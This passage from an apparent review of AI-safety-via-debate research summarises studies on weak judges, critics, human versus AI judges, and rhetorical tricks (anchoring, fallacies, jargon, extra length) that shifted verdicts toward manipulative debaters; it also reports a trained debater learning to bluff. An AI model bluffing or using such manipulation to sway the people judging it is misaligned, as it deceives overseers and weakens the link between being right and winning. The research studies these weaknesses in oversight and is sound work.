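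Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. For the three pairs that benefited, the judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the replies that followed the first critique. Replies had helped Alice when Kenton's team used the weakened judge, but those debaters were training to win, and Bob had learned to bluff. Alice's reply gave the judge a reason to doubt Bob. Judges need such replies less when the critic has no reason to invent flaws.

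Instead of training a model, which takes more compute, researchers at Arcadia Alignment had a model write many solutions and critiques for each question, then selected the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline, but selecting the most effective critiques produced no significant further gain.

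This seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a critic who didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. The results may differ because of how much the generator could adapt. A long training run gives it far more opportunity to discover a fixed critic's blind spots than choosing the best of 20 solutions does. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its selection may have been too weak to reveal the benefit of a better critic, and its main experiments used only 28 questions.

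### How well do people judge AI debates?

Most of these judges were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Before reading a debate, each judge chose between a true and a false claim. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

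People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, so they still chose the false claim 42% of the time. Among those who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have improved even if the debates had only confused people into guessing at random. The final scores are therefore a fairer comparison than the 16-point rise, and they differ by about nine points.

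AI judges did not consistently benefit. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both started far above the human judges, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. No such method significantly helped groups of AI judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it. More varied groups showed the opposite pattern. Adding judges who share the same weaknesses may therefore do little to help a group reach the right answer.

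### Rhetoric that moves the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and instructions not to invent facts. Each person read one debate and decided who was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

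The researchers had AI models write 68 debates based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side used a technique meant to exploit a known bias:

- anchoring, which takes advantage of people's attachment to the first information they receive
- logical fallacies, such as presenting a false choice between two options
- unnecessary technical or legal jargon
- extra length

Debaters used each technique to argue for the truth in half of the debates and for the false accusation in the other half, so the researchers could separate the technique's effect from the effect of being right.

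On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side with an otherwise even chance of winning would win about 59% of the time by using them. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study supports an overall effect without showing which techniques caused it.

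The researchers also selected manipulations that were likely to work. Six AI models judged every debate first, and a manipulated debate went into the study only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulative side and none away from it. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version. So the 8.6 points don't estimate the effect of typical rhetoric. They may be closer to what a debater could achieve by practising against AI judges before facing a person, which is a realistic concern for models trained with AI feedback.

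Liu and colleagues instructed only one side to use these techniques and did not study whether debaters would learn them on their own. In training, both sides could learn them, and the effects might partly cancel out. But if the techniques still decide some debates, they weaken the link between being right and winning.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have judged it biased because they had already rejected it.

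Among the 242 participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look for such evidence would help, since the participants who focused on it may have been more careful readers, but it would be easy to test.

The order of speaking may matter too. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each mystery, and the truthful side spoke first in two of the four, so those two may just have been easier.

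An AI judge showed the opposite preference in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), favouring the second speaker when that speaker could respond to the first within the same round. The debates concerned moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer, so one side being right can't explain the judge's preference. The critic in a debate about a proposed solution has the same advantage, because nobody can criticise a solution before seeing it.

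The same experiments give some support to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues first recorded which positions the AI debaters consistently took, then found that the debaters were more persuasive when defending those positions than when arguing against them. But when another AI model compared arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own position as better written and more relevant. A judge who rewards good writing could therefore favour a debater arguing against its own position.
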